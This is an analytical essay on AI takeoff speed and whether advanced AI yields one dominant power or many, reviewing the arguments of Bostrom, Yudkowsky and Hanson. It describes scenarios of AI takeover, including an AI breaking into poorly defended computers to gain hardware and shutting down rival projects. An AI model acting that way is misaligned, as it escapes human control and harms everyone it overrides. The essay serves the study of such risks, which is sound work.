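# Takeoff Speed and Whether Advanced AI Will Have One Winner or Many

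## What singleton, multipolar and takeoff mean

Many people who study advanced AI expect machines to surpass humans at most intellectual work, but they disagree about who will then hold power. Some picture a singleton, a single AI system (or the company or government that controls it) that can overrule everyone else on Earth. Others picture a multipolar outcome, which is closer to today's economy, with many rival developers and systems, customers, regulators, and nobody in overall charge. Writers often trace this disagreement to the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Speed does matter, but only together with several other assumptions that people state less often.

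Four people have shaped most of the debate. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term singleton and argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project far ahead of the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that year that growth might be very fast but that many parties would share in it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that weaker AI systems would transform the world before the strongest ones arrived. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the dispute, describes him as the heir to Hanson's gradualist position.

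Hanson and Yudkowsky come close to being the two readers above. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, both accept that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and will more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. This scenario combines several conditions, so someone who thought sudden growth very likely, but growth in one place very unlikely, would give it a low probability, like Hanson, while agreeing with Yudkowsky about the speed.

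### Singletons

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it, but two singletons could both exist if they were too far apart to affect each other.

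Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans, and an "upload", a biological mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In the first, all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. In the second, a moral code spreads because it tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, its followers form a singleton.

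Only two of those six require superintelligence, and neither requires it to develop at a particular speed. A machine could become supreme whether it took two days or eighty years to surpass its makers.

A singleton also need not be uniform or oppressive. Bostrom compares the possible variety inside one to that of a liberal democracy, where people pursue many different goals, and he imagines an AI that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. He thinks all singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems. They could stop an arms race, for example, or a scramble to colonise space that would use up resources for no common benefit. The drawback is that everyone depends on a single order. When a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and more successful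 countries provide a model for reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because there would be no rival states to overtake it, take in its people or serve as a model.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this more likely true than not, and he gives several separate reasons:

- Social organisation has grown in scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies.
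- Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority, although cryptography might hinder one.
- A catastrophe could build support for world government, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.
- An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology could use its lead to stop others from catching up.

Only the last of these involves a race between AI projects. The historical trend is rather weak evidence, because the international bodies it has led to mostly cannot overrule their strongest members, which a singleton must be able to do. Even someone persuaded by the trend learns little from it about AI, because the singleton hypothesis has no date. A person can consistently accept the hypothesis and predict a multipolar takeoff, for example by expecting many parties to develop advanced AI and then merge by treaty a century later.

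### Multipolar outcomes and decisive advantages

A multipolar outcome is a world in which several actors of comparable power remain and none can overrule the rest. Whether a world is multipolar depends on the number of independent actors, which may be very different from the number of AI systems. If one company directed a million AI systems and nobody could resist it, the result would be a singleton. Three governments with one system each would make a multipolar world if each could deter the others. The actors need not be equally powerful or at peace.

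Bostrom uses the concept of a decisive strategic advantage to explain how a race between projects could lead to a singleton. This is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, though its holder may not use it. Participants in an online reading group on his book (Katja Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*) argued over whether the United States had such an advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs but did not try to take over the world. One thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities early. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and was unlikely to have collapsed after losing a few cities.

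### From a short takeoff to a single winner

Spelled out in full, the argument that a fast takeoff will produce one winner has five steps:

1. Takeoff is short.
2. The gain in capability is local: it happens inside one project and stays there while the rest of the world lags.
3. The front-runner therefore has a large lead at the time when a lead matters.
4. A lead of that size gives a decisive strategic advantage.
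5. The leader uses the advantage, and a singleton results.

A laboratory's lead depends on spillover as well as on the speed of takeoff. Spillover is the spread of one project's advances to others by sale, publication, imitation, staff moves or theft. If a laboratory begins a month-long takeoff six months before its nearest rival and nothing leaks, it finishes five months before the rival starts. If it sells access to each improved system during that month, or a thief copies the design in the first week, the rival advances too, and the lead may shrink to days.

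People disagree more about whether such a lead will arise than about what it would be worth. In a comment in Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that there are several reasons to expect very fast changes in capability to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

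The claim that the leader would use its advantage is about motives. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the things that hold human leaders back would not apply to an artificial system. For instance, people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might not be. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a scenario of near-term AI development, makes an argument that also applies to human leaders. If superintelligence gives an advantage like that of the first nuclear weapons, whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to act before a rival catches up, and might manage it without bloodshed. The essay also notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, but it did not. So in the standard historical example, the holder of the supposed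 advantage let it lapse. This single case, involving a human government and a disputed advantage, is thin evidence about how an AI or a different government would behave.

### Why short and local often go unsaid

Many versions of the argument start at the third step. In his note on singletons, Bostrom begins with an agency that has already "obtained such a lead" and explains what it could do next. He doesn't explain in that passage how the lead arose or why nobody else shared in the breakthrough. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also starts from the case where one party gets there first.

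Hanson's restatement of Yudkowsky's view also leaves out rival machines. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he summarises the view roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, which people can hardly do with their brains. Its intelligence therefore grows faster than a human brain's, and the growth speeds up as the machine gets smarter. A system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage, so with a big enough difference in rates one computer could go from below human level to world domination in a few days. This summary compares the machine only with a human brain, and not with other machines that could rewrite their own code just as well. Yudkowsky did not accept the summary as it stood and recast the thesis in terms of feedback between an AI's output and its own efficiency at finding solutions, but his version in that reply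 doesn't include rival machines either.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". In the same passage, he defines "fast" as weeks or hours, and "foom", his word for the event, as an AI far smarter than anything else around. He does not define "local" there, though he devoted a separate post to locality during the debate.

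One reason for the omission is probably that a short takeoff seems to keep the gain local automatically. Publishing, hiring and imitation take months, so they could not spread the gain during a takeoff that lasted a weekend, although someone could still steal a file. This reasoning gets weaker as the takeoff gets longer, and Yudkowsky allowed for a longer one. In a list of his positions, he wrote that the core argument did not require the foom to take only a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were "still talking about a local foom", and that keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of. He may be right, but over two years the gain stays local only if somebody keeps a secret or maintains some other barrier,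 and we cannot tell whether they will succeed from a theory of how quickly an AI can improve itself.

### Three meanings of "fast"

The shortness of takeoff causes trouble of its own, because people use "fast takeoff" for at least three different things.

Fast takeoff can mean a takeoff that is short in calendar time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen usages of "takeoff", of which Bostrom's is the plainest. He measures the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. By his definition, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries.

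Another meaning is discontinuous, which describes the shape of the curve. Barnett uses Grace's definition, in which a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have suggested. Grace gives its size in years. If a measure had been rising by ten points a year and one new system added fifty, that would be a discontinuity of five years. It can also be unclear when the jump is supposed to come. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the "sudden emergence" of generally capable AI, after a run of mostly inconsequential systems, from an "explosive aftermath", in which capabilities transform suddenly once such AI exists. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* notes that it is often unclear which of the two people mean by "hard takeoff".

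A takeoff can be smooth and still very fast. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, rates that few people living through them would call slow. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the usual terms confuse smoothness with timelines, and that "smooth" and "sharp" are better. As its title suggests, a smooth takeoff may bring the most capable systems sooner than a long quiet period followed by a jump would, because people start using AI to develop AI early on.

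The remaining meaning of "fast" is faster than everyone else, and Hanson's position is a useful test of it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting, if past trends continue, a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year. He mainly has in mind emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that can do those people's work. Barnett warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow growth. Hanson rejects growth so uneven that one project, or a handful of them, outstrips the rest of the world. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces on his website, Hanson's book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, likens the "local intelligence explosion" to a super-villain comic book plot, with a lone genius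 in a hidden laboratory.

A project gains a lead by improving faster than its rivals. If every project's capability rises a thousandfold in a month, their ranking and the ratios between them stay the same. If one project's capability grows by 10% a year while its rivals stand still, it will be about seventeen times as capable as they are after thirty years, even though its growth was slow and smooth. A short or discontinuous takeoff can make a large lead more likely, but only if something keeps the other projects from improving at the same pace.

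## Takeoff duration and Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Other projects may improve more slowly than the leader because they have not yet reached the level where rapid improvement begins. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) bases his case for a single winner on this possibility. He argues in chapter 4 that takeoff will probably last a few years at most, and perhaps only hours or days. In chapter 5 he compares this with the delay between rival projects in earlier technology races, which has usually been months or years. If takeoff is much shorter than the delay, the leader will complete its takeoff before any rival begins one.

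Bostrom classes takeoffs as fast (a few days at most), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or more). He measures them from human level, meaning the ability of an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country, to what he calls "strong superintelligence". In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to negotiate treaties, train experts and replace policies that failed. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions and security systems but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, they would depend on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

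### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom analyses the length of takeoff with one formula:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom concedes that this formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities. It is mainly useful for separating the question of how much effort will go into the system from the question of how much each unit of effort will achieve.

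The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world, which supplies things like better chips and published research. At first the system contributes very little. The crossover is when it starts to contribute more than the staff and the outside world combined. After that, each improvement adds substantially to the effort available for the next one.

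Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and recalcitrance stays constant, so that one unit of effort always adds 0.1 to its intelligence each month. If an outside team supplies all the effort, at a steady one unit, intelligence rises in a straight line and reaches 8 after 70 months. Now suppose the system does all the work and its effort always equals its intelligence. It gains 0.1 a month at first, 0.2 a month when its intelligence reaches 2, and 0.4 a month when it reaches 4. Its intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every seven months and passing 1,000 within the same 70 months.

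The feedback does not by itself make takeoff short, because the doubling time depends entirely on the level of recalcitrance. If one unit of effort added 0.1 every minute, the same equation would give a doubling time of seven minutes. Bostrom thinks doubling times of seconds are possible where growth comes from software, but he expects growth to take longer where it depends on building new computers or factories.

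He also works through a more explosive case. Suppose that constant outside effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software improvements combined. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, so that a system twice as capable is also twice as easy to improve. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance keeps falling this way past the crossover, where the system's own effort equals the outside effort. Total effort has then doubled and keeps growing, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after that just under five, and the third under three. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level shortly before month 18, when the equation gives an infinite value, though physical limits would intervene first.

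Bostrom offers both models only as illustrations, and it is easy to construct one in which growth does not speed up. If a system twice as capable were twice as hard to improve, a machine doing all its own research would gain the same amount of capability every month. Growth speeds up only if recalcitrance rises more slowly than the system's own effort. Bostrom is right that a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves meets this condition, but we cannot learn from the formula whether the real curve does.

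### Is a human-level system easy to improve?

Bostrom therefore looks for reasons why recalcitrance might be low just after a machine reaches human level. One is that hardware may be easy to add. If the program runs on a personal computer, a project could run it on thousands of times as much computing power for about a million dollars. Another is that the machine could learn quickly from existing text. If it read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, it might master the Library of Congress within weeks. He calls unused resources of this kind overhangs. Algorithms are harder to judge, but he suggests that one missing insight might delay human-level AI for years, and that the system might jump far past human level as soon as someone found it.

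In *Superintelligence 6*, the discussion of chapter 4 in Grace's reading group, one participant asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Similarly, developers would presumably have already used any cheap hardware. Another comment was that the missing-insight story would fit any technology equally well, and that such things rarely happen on a large scale.

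The objection about reading has held up well, because developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most tasks. The objection about hardware is less conclusive, because the computers that train a model can then run many copies of it. Bostrom acknowledged that the first human-level machine might need expensive supercomputers, which would make it costly to scale up.

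If the overhangs are mostly gone, the case for a short takeoff depends on optimization power, which Bostrom expects to rise in two phases. Before the crossover, a promising project attracts money, researchers and computers. After it, the system increasingly does the work of improving itself. But a project can attract more effort without producing more useful work than everyone else combined. Another comment in *Superintelligence 6* noted that effort on various projects increases all the time without any of them growing to rival the rest of the world.

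In the session on chapter 5, Grace observed that before the crossover, most of the improvement in a project's system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as quickly. This is close to Hanson's main complaint about the book. Bostrom partly answers it by saying that a project's own staff may contribute more to its system than the outside world does, since most outside researchers are working on other things. He cites the Manhattan Project, which gathered a very large fraction of the world's best physicists in one place, but he also says that most projects have only a small fraction of the relevant talent. So the rest of the world could easily keep pace early in a takeoff, with the leader pulling away only near the crossover.

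Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one. He admits that a change of this size and speed has no precedent, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries. He also says the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level is not well known. Because his conclusion depends heavily on that curve, it is better read as a judgement than as a result of the formula.

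### Delays between rival projects

Bostrom estimates how far apart two AI projects might be by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Delay (Bostrom's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
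| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The dates for the fusion bomb do not match the 36-month delay. The Soviet test of August 1953 came only nine months after the American one. The 36 months fit the first Soviet two-stage bomb, of November 1955, which was closer in design to what the Americans had tested. So even for bombs, the length of a delay depends on what counts as the same technology. This will probably be harder to decide for AI, and Bostrom notes that rival software products often cannot be compared directly.

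Bostrom takes a typical delay to be a few months to a few years. All six delays are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, which is precise enough for his argument. But the six are a small sample of government programmes in two countries, and all of them required a lot of physical equipment. He suggests that mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more closely. Academics published two central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s. That is again a delay of several years, although here the leader kept its discovery secret.

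The delay before rivals catch up with a leader has become much shorter over history. China, for example, kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and globalisation may shorten delays further, but he expects a lower limit, because some projects will always have better staff or better luck. Even a rival that could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a superior approach.

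### A six-month lead in three takeoffs

Suppose the leader reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival, and both then take the same time to complete their takeoffs.

If one project begins its takeoff six months before its rival and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the rival begins. Bostrom considers it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He uses "fast" loosely, and in chapter 5 it includes takeoffs of several weeks, but a project with a six-month lead would still finish before its rival began.

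If takeoff lasts twenty years, a rival that starts six months after the leader will be in takeoff alongside it for nineteen and a half years. If capability grew a thousandfold in that time at a constant percentage rate, the leader would be about 19% ahead while both were in takeoff. Bostrom considers it highly likely that several projects would go through a slow takeoff in parallel.

If takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival, their takeoffs overlap for six months, and Bostrom says the outcome could easily go either way. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage despite the overlap. But if the crossover comes after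 three months and strong superintelligence takes another nine, the rival reaches the crossover in month 9 and has been improving itself for three months by the time the leader finishes.

The number of projects in takeoff at the same time is therefore a poor guide to the number of winners. Bostrom says the relevant number is how many projects come out close enough in capability that none has a decisive advantage. He compares the leader to a cyclist who reaches the top of a hill first and speeds away down the other side while the follower is still climbing. A leader could pull away like this in a slow takeoff too. If nineteen years and eleven months of gradual progress were followed by one explosive month, a leader with a six-month head start would finish before its rival reached the explosive part. The head start therefore has to be compared with the length of the fastest part of the takeoff,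 which may be much shorter than the whole.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the three classes, but in an invented example, the chance of a single winner depends heavily on the moderate class, where comparing durations is least conclusive. Suppose fast, moderate and slow takeoffs have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and that 95% of fast takeoffs and 10% of slow ones produce a single winner. If 50% of moderate takeoffs also do, the overall probability of a single winner is about 52%. It rises to about 64% if 80% of moderate takeoffs do, and falls to about 40% if only 20% do.

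### What narrows or widens the gap

The lead in these examples stays at six months, but Bostrom expects a real lead to shrink or grow. Followers can copy the leader's ideas, especially where intellectual property is weakly protected. In many of the Cold War races, the follower benefited from espionage and public information. Just knowing that something is possible can encourage others to try. Governments may also tax the leader heavily, break it up or take it over. Bostrom thinks states would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, and that a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. Nationalisation would change who held the lead but might not shrink it.

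Other factors favour the leader. A follower that is too far behind may not understand the leader's latest advances, or may lack the technology to use them. The leader may learn to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. Bostrom adds that the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own, so the system could grow without the office politics that hold back large companies. It would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe. Speed can also make a lead of a given length more valuable. A team of emulations running 100,000 times faster than a human brain would do 50,000 years of thinking in six months.

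Most of these advantages belong to a leader that already has a very capable AI or a large lead. They help explain how a gap might grow but explain little about how it opened. Bostrom expects the project to have the usual problems of human organisations, including difficulty keeping trade secrets, as long as people run it.

He also makes the conclusion explicitly conditional, saying that a singleton is likely if there is no extensive collaboration before the takeoff. For instance, many countries might support a joint project, which with enough money could well be first, particularly if any rivals had to stay small and hidden. There would still be one leading project, but many governments would have a say in it. Bostrom is cautious about the prospects for such a project, because countries built the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider together mainly to share the cost,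 and neither had such large security implications. A member of a joint AI project might also use the shared insights in a secret project of its own. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally.

### Singletons that form later

Bostrom thinks that one power might still become dominant after a multipolar takeoff. In chapter 11 he describes several ways this could happen, none of which requires the first takeoff to be fast.

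The most direct is a second technological jump. Two projects might complete the first takeoff a few days apart, without either getting far enough ahead to dominate. But superintelligent researchers might then work thousands or millions of times faster than human ones and complete the next big breakthrough in hours, so a lead of a few days would be enough for one project to dominate. For example, if the first superintelligent machines were emulations, the second jump could come when they built a self-improving AI.

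Bostrom points out that the effect would disappear if copying and espionage sped up as much as research did. A breakthrough that takes an hour to develop gives its owner a large advantage if rivals need three days to copy it, and hardly any if they need ten minutes. So the question about spillover applies to the second takeoff as well as the first.

A singleton might also form because large organisations become easier to run. Bostrom discusses Carl Shulman's argument that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Firms and states are limited in size partly because their members pursue their own interests, a problem superorganisms would not have. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal mind.

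Bostrom admits that other changes might favour fragmentation instead. He suggests that this uncertainty is a reason to take a singleton more seriously, because an upheaval might make possible political arrangements that now seem unachievable. That argument would only persuade someone who started out thinking a singleton was unlikely. Bostrom already thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not, and an upheaval could just as well undo the trend towards larger states that was part of his reason.

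The remaining route is a treaty among the survivors of a multipolar takeoff, who would have a lot to gain from avoiding wars and arms races. Each would need to know that the others were keeping their promises. New inspection technology might help, but new methods of concealment might cancel the gain. An official might defeat even a reliable lie detector by ordering a violation and then erasing their own memory of the order. Bostrom leaves open whether checking compliance would become easier or harder overall.

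Bostrom has since written a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presents as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking change from the precautionary stance of his 2014 book. The paper is about when to build superintelligence, and someone could change their mind about that and still expect takeoff to be over before a second project got started.

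## Local capability gain and Yudkowsky's argument

Bostrom's comparison of durations does not explain why a leader's gains would stay with the leader. Yudkowsky had addressed this question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, during his debate with Hanson. An ordinary firm gets most of its progress from people outside it, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI project might one day produce nearly all of its own. Its gains would then compound inside the project, turning a small lead into a very large one.

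### Producing your own progress

Yudkowsky first explains why this did not happen with computers. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, hoped that better tools would help people build still better tools. But a software team buys its chips and electricity from other companies, and it learns most of what it knows from other people's research. Making a team 50% more productive speeds up the progress it uses by 0.5% if the team creates 1% of that progress, and by 45% if it creates 90%.

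In *Total Nano Domination*, a November 2008 post, Yudkowsky considers the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that builds things atom by atom and has a much shorter supply chain. It could make its own solar cells and more nanofactories from nearby materials. He guesses that nobody given a modern computer in 1950, not even the Soviet Union, could have used it to take over the world, because nobody had the factories to make more. Someone given a nanofactory and a library of designs might have managed it.

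Yudkowsky did not think nanotechnology alone would produce a winner. Machines can be partly self-replicating, so by the time one country had machines that could copy themselves completely, others would have machines that made 90% or 99% of their own parts. The leader would also still have to design weapons, and design is slow even when manufacturing is free. He was therefore willing to believe in a gradual ascent in which no state got a sudden advantage. He worried more about a project that could also copy its designers and speed them up.

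### A fifty-minute lead

Suppose nanotechnology is already mature and several states run emulations of researchers at 10,000 times human speed. Each emulation can then do about 347 days of thinking in 50 minutes.

Now one state discovers, fifty minutes before anyone else, how to make its emulations think 50% faster. In that time its researchers do almost a year and a half of work while their rivals do almost a year. Yudkowsky supposes that the leader's researchers use the extra half-year to find two more improvements of the same size. The three improvements together multiply their speed by about 3.4, so when the rivals get the first one, the leader's researchers still think 2.25 times as fast. Today a 50% improvement in a laboratory is routine technology news, because someone has to build a factory before anyone can use it.

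Most of this advantage comes from the speed of the emulations. If the first ones arrived while computers were still slow, and ran at a hundredth of human speed, a fifty-minute lead would give them only thirty seconds of thought. Yudkowsky himself says that such emulations would give their owners no special advantage unless they found some spectacular way to enhance intelligence even at low speed.

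He also allows for trade. The states might share every advance and stay level, or they might share enough that most of each state's research came from abroad, in which case a local improvement would again add little. He concludes that races become less stable as the competitors produce more of what they need themselves, though he doesn't claim that such a world could never be stable.

### Why he expected AI to be worse

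Emulations and nanotechnology were the easy case. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting larger gaps between AI projects.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the system that does the improving. Bostrom later expected this feedback to drive progress after the crossover. Human technology has grown roughly exponentially although human brains have stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected faster growth once the researchers themselves were improving. He thought this loop would either fizzle out or explode. Steady growth at a manageable pace would require further improvements to get harder at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

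Yudkowsky argues that unused hardware could start an intelligence explosion. In *Hard Takeoff*, he imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then gets more computers by renting them or breaking into poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made its research only ten times faster, fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger machine. He contrasts this with human evolution, which took about five million years to enlarge the brain fivefold. He also suggests that the right algorithm might suddenly allow high-grade thinking at computer speed, since processors in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, while neurons fire a hundred or so times.

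He also expected insight to matter more in AI than in nanotechnology, so a project with an important idea could be far ahead of one without it. He thought the largest jump would come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to do its designers' job. He saw a faint hint of such thresholds in the difference between people and chimpanzees, whose brains have broadly similar anatomy. But he admitted that evolution had had time to make many separate changes.

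His remaining reason was that AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they knew. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he points out that a programmer in 2008 could download raw data for a new AI system but could not buy ready-made knowledge for it. Two AIs that each learned about the same apple would store their ideas about it in different forms, even if they had started with identical code. Different designs would make translation harder still, and as computing got cheaper it would be easier for each AI to relearn everything from the data. Improvements to code would also be hard to transfer. AIs clever enough to adapt one another's improvements could already do AI theory, so he would expect the explosion to have begun by then.

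Recursion and spare hardware would speed up any project that had them. Only the insight gap and the difficulty of exchange explain why other projects would not keep up, and the argument about exchange applies mainly to AIs. But a researcher who changes jobs can rebuild an idea for the new employer's system. Yudkowsky accepted that abstract insights would be easier to trade than code or stored knowledge, but he noted that only a few algorithms had ever become widely used.

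### Smooth, steep and cliffs

Hanson had complained that people can turn any new technology into a war by expecting one. In reply, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape:

- **Smooth.** No single participant wins everything, even if nobody shares technology.
- **Steep.** If participants keep their advances to themselves, one pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they share, the front-runner controls only a small fraction of progress and cannot dominate.
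- **Cliffs.** Progress contains sudden jumps or is naturally hard to share. Participants may trade everything they have up to some date, but whoever makes the next discovery then has the option of taking over. Alternatively, one of them can stop sharing, keep following everyone else's open research and add private advances to it.

Yudkowsky thought the landscape was probably steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. Hanson's complaint fits a steep landscape well, because participants who expect their rivals to hoard technology have a reason to hoard it too, which produces the winner they feared. If the landscape has cliffs, good will among the participants would not be enough to prevent a single winner.

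In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky defines a winner-take-all technology as one where, other things being equal, some local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. He calls this a property of the technology and "not a moral stance". He allows that agreements might prevent this situation, such as treaties enforced by inspecting the AIs' source code. Whether an AI used the option would depend on its goals. An AI that valued sharing and trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000 would take over, while another might want to leave people alone.

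Yudkowsky also wanted a singleton, and found a future without one "obviously abhorrent". Such a future would allow the arms races and the scramble for space that Bostrom thought a singleton could stop, and nobody could prevent a sadist from torturing simulated minds in a private star system. If AI turned out to improve too slowly for one system to take over, he wanted emulations to set up a constitutional order under majority control, which would also be a kind of singleton. His prediction that one AI would take over is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking, because he expected the most likely winner to be a carelessly built AI that would destroy everything he valued.

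### Chimpanzees, China and chain reactions

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the question with an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate depends on how much each round yields and how long it takes. An AI that could reinvest its improvements immediately, without waiting for a new chip factory, would be like the faster pile.

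Yudkowsky then asks why, if knowledge compounds, the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead of the others. He answers that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Our ancestors, by contrast, pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees.

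Yudkowsky describes two extreme scenarios for AI. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their designs are incompatible. One project makes an algorithmic improvement it does not share, and its AI can spread onto more and more hardware while still pursuing a single set of goals. The AI's abilities rise sharply towards the end, so a seven-day lead is enough for it to shut down or restrict every competitor. In the global scenario, many projects have similar AIs and trade improvements freely. Each project gets most of its progress from outside and earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. By the time anyone can solve 90% of an important problem, somebody else can solve 88% of it.

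Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected the returns on self-improvement to be so large that the other conditions would hardly matter. If a simple trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. This is an extreme case of Bostrom's comparison between the length of a takeoff and the delay between projects. He now relied less on the incompatibility of AI designs. He acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and that this and Hanson's arguments had made the global case "not completely unthinkable" to him. He added that the outcome might even be close enough for policy to decide it.

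In 2021 Yudkowsky also acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. He took this as a sign that events can be more extreme than his confident predictions. But it also counts against parts of that view. In 2008 he had described a path on which programmers with only partial insight push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware, while the AI contributes little to its own design. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Language models have followed a very similar path. Most of the leading ones also share one basic architecture, the transformer, and developers can train one model on another's answers, so exchange between models has turned out easier than he expected.

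### Could software improve itself fast enough?

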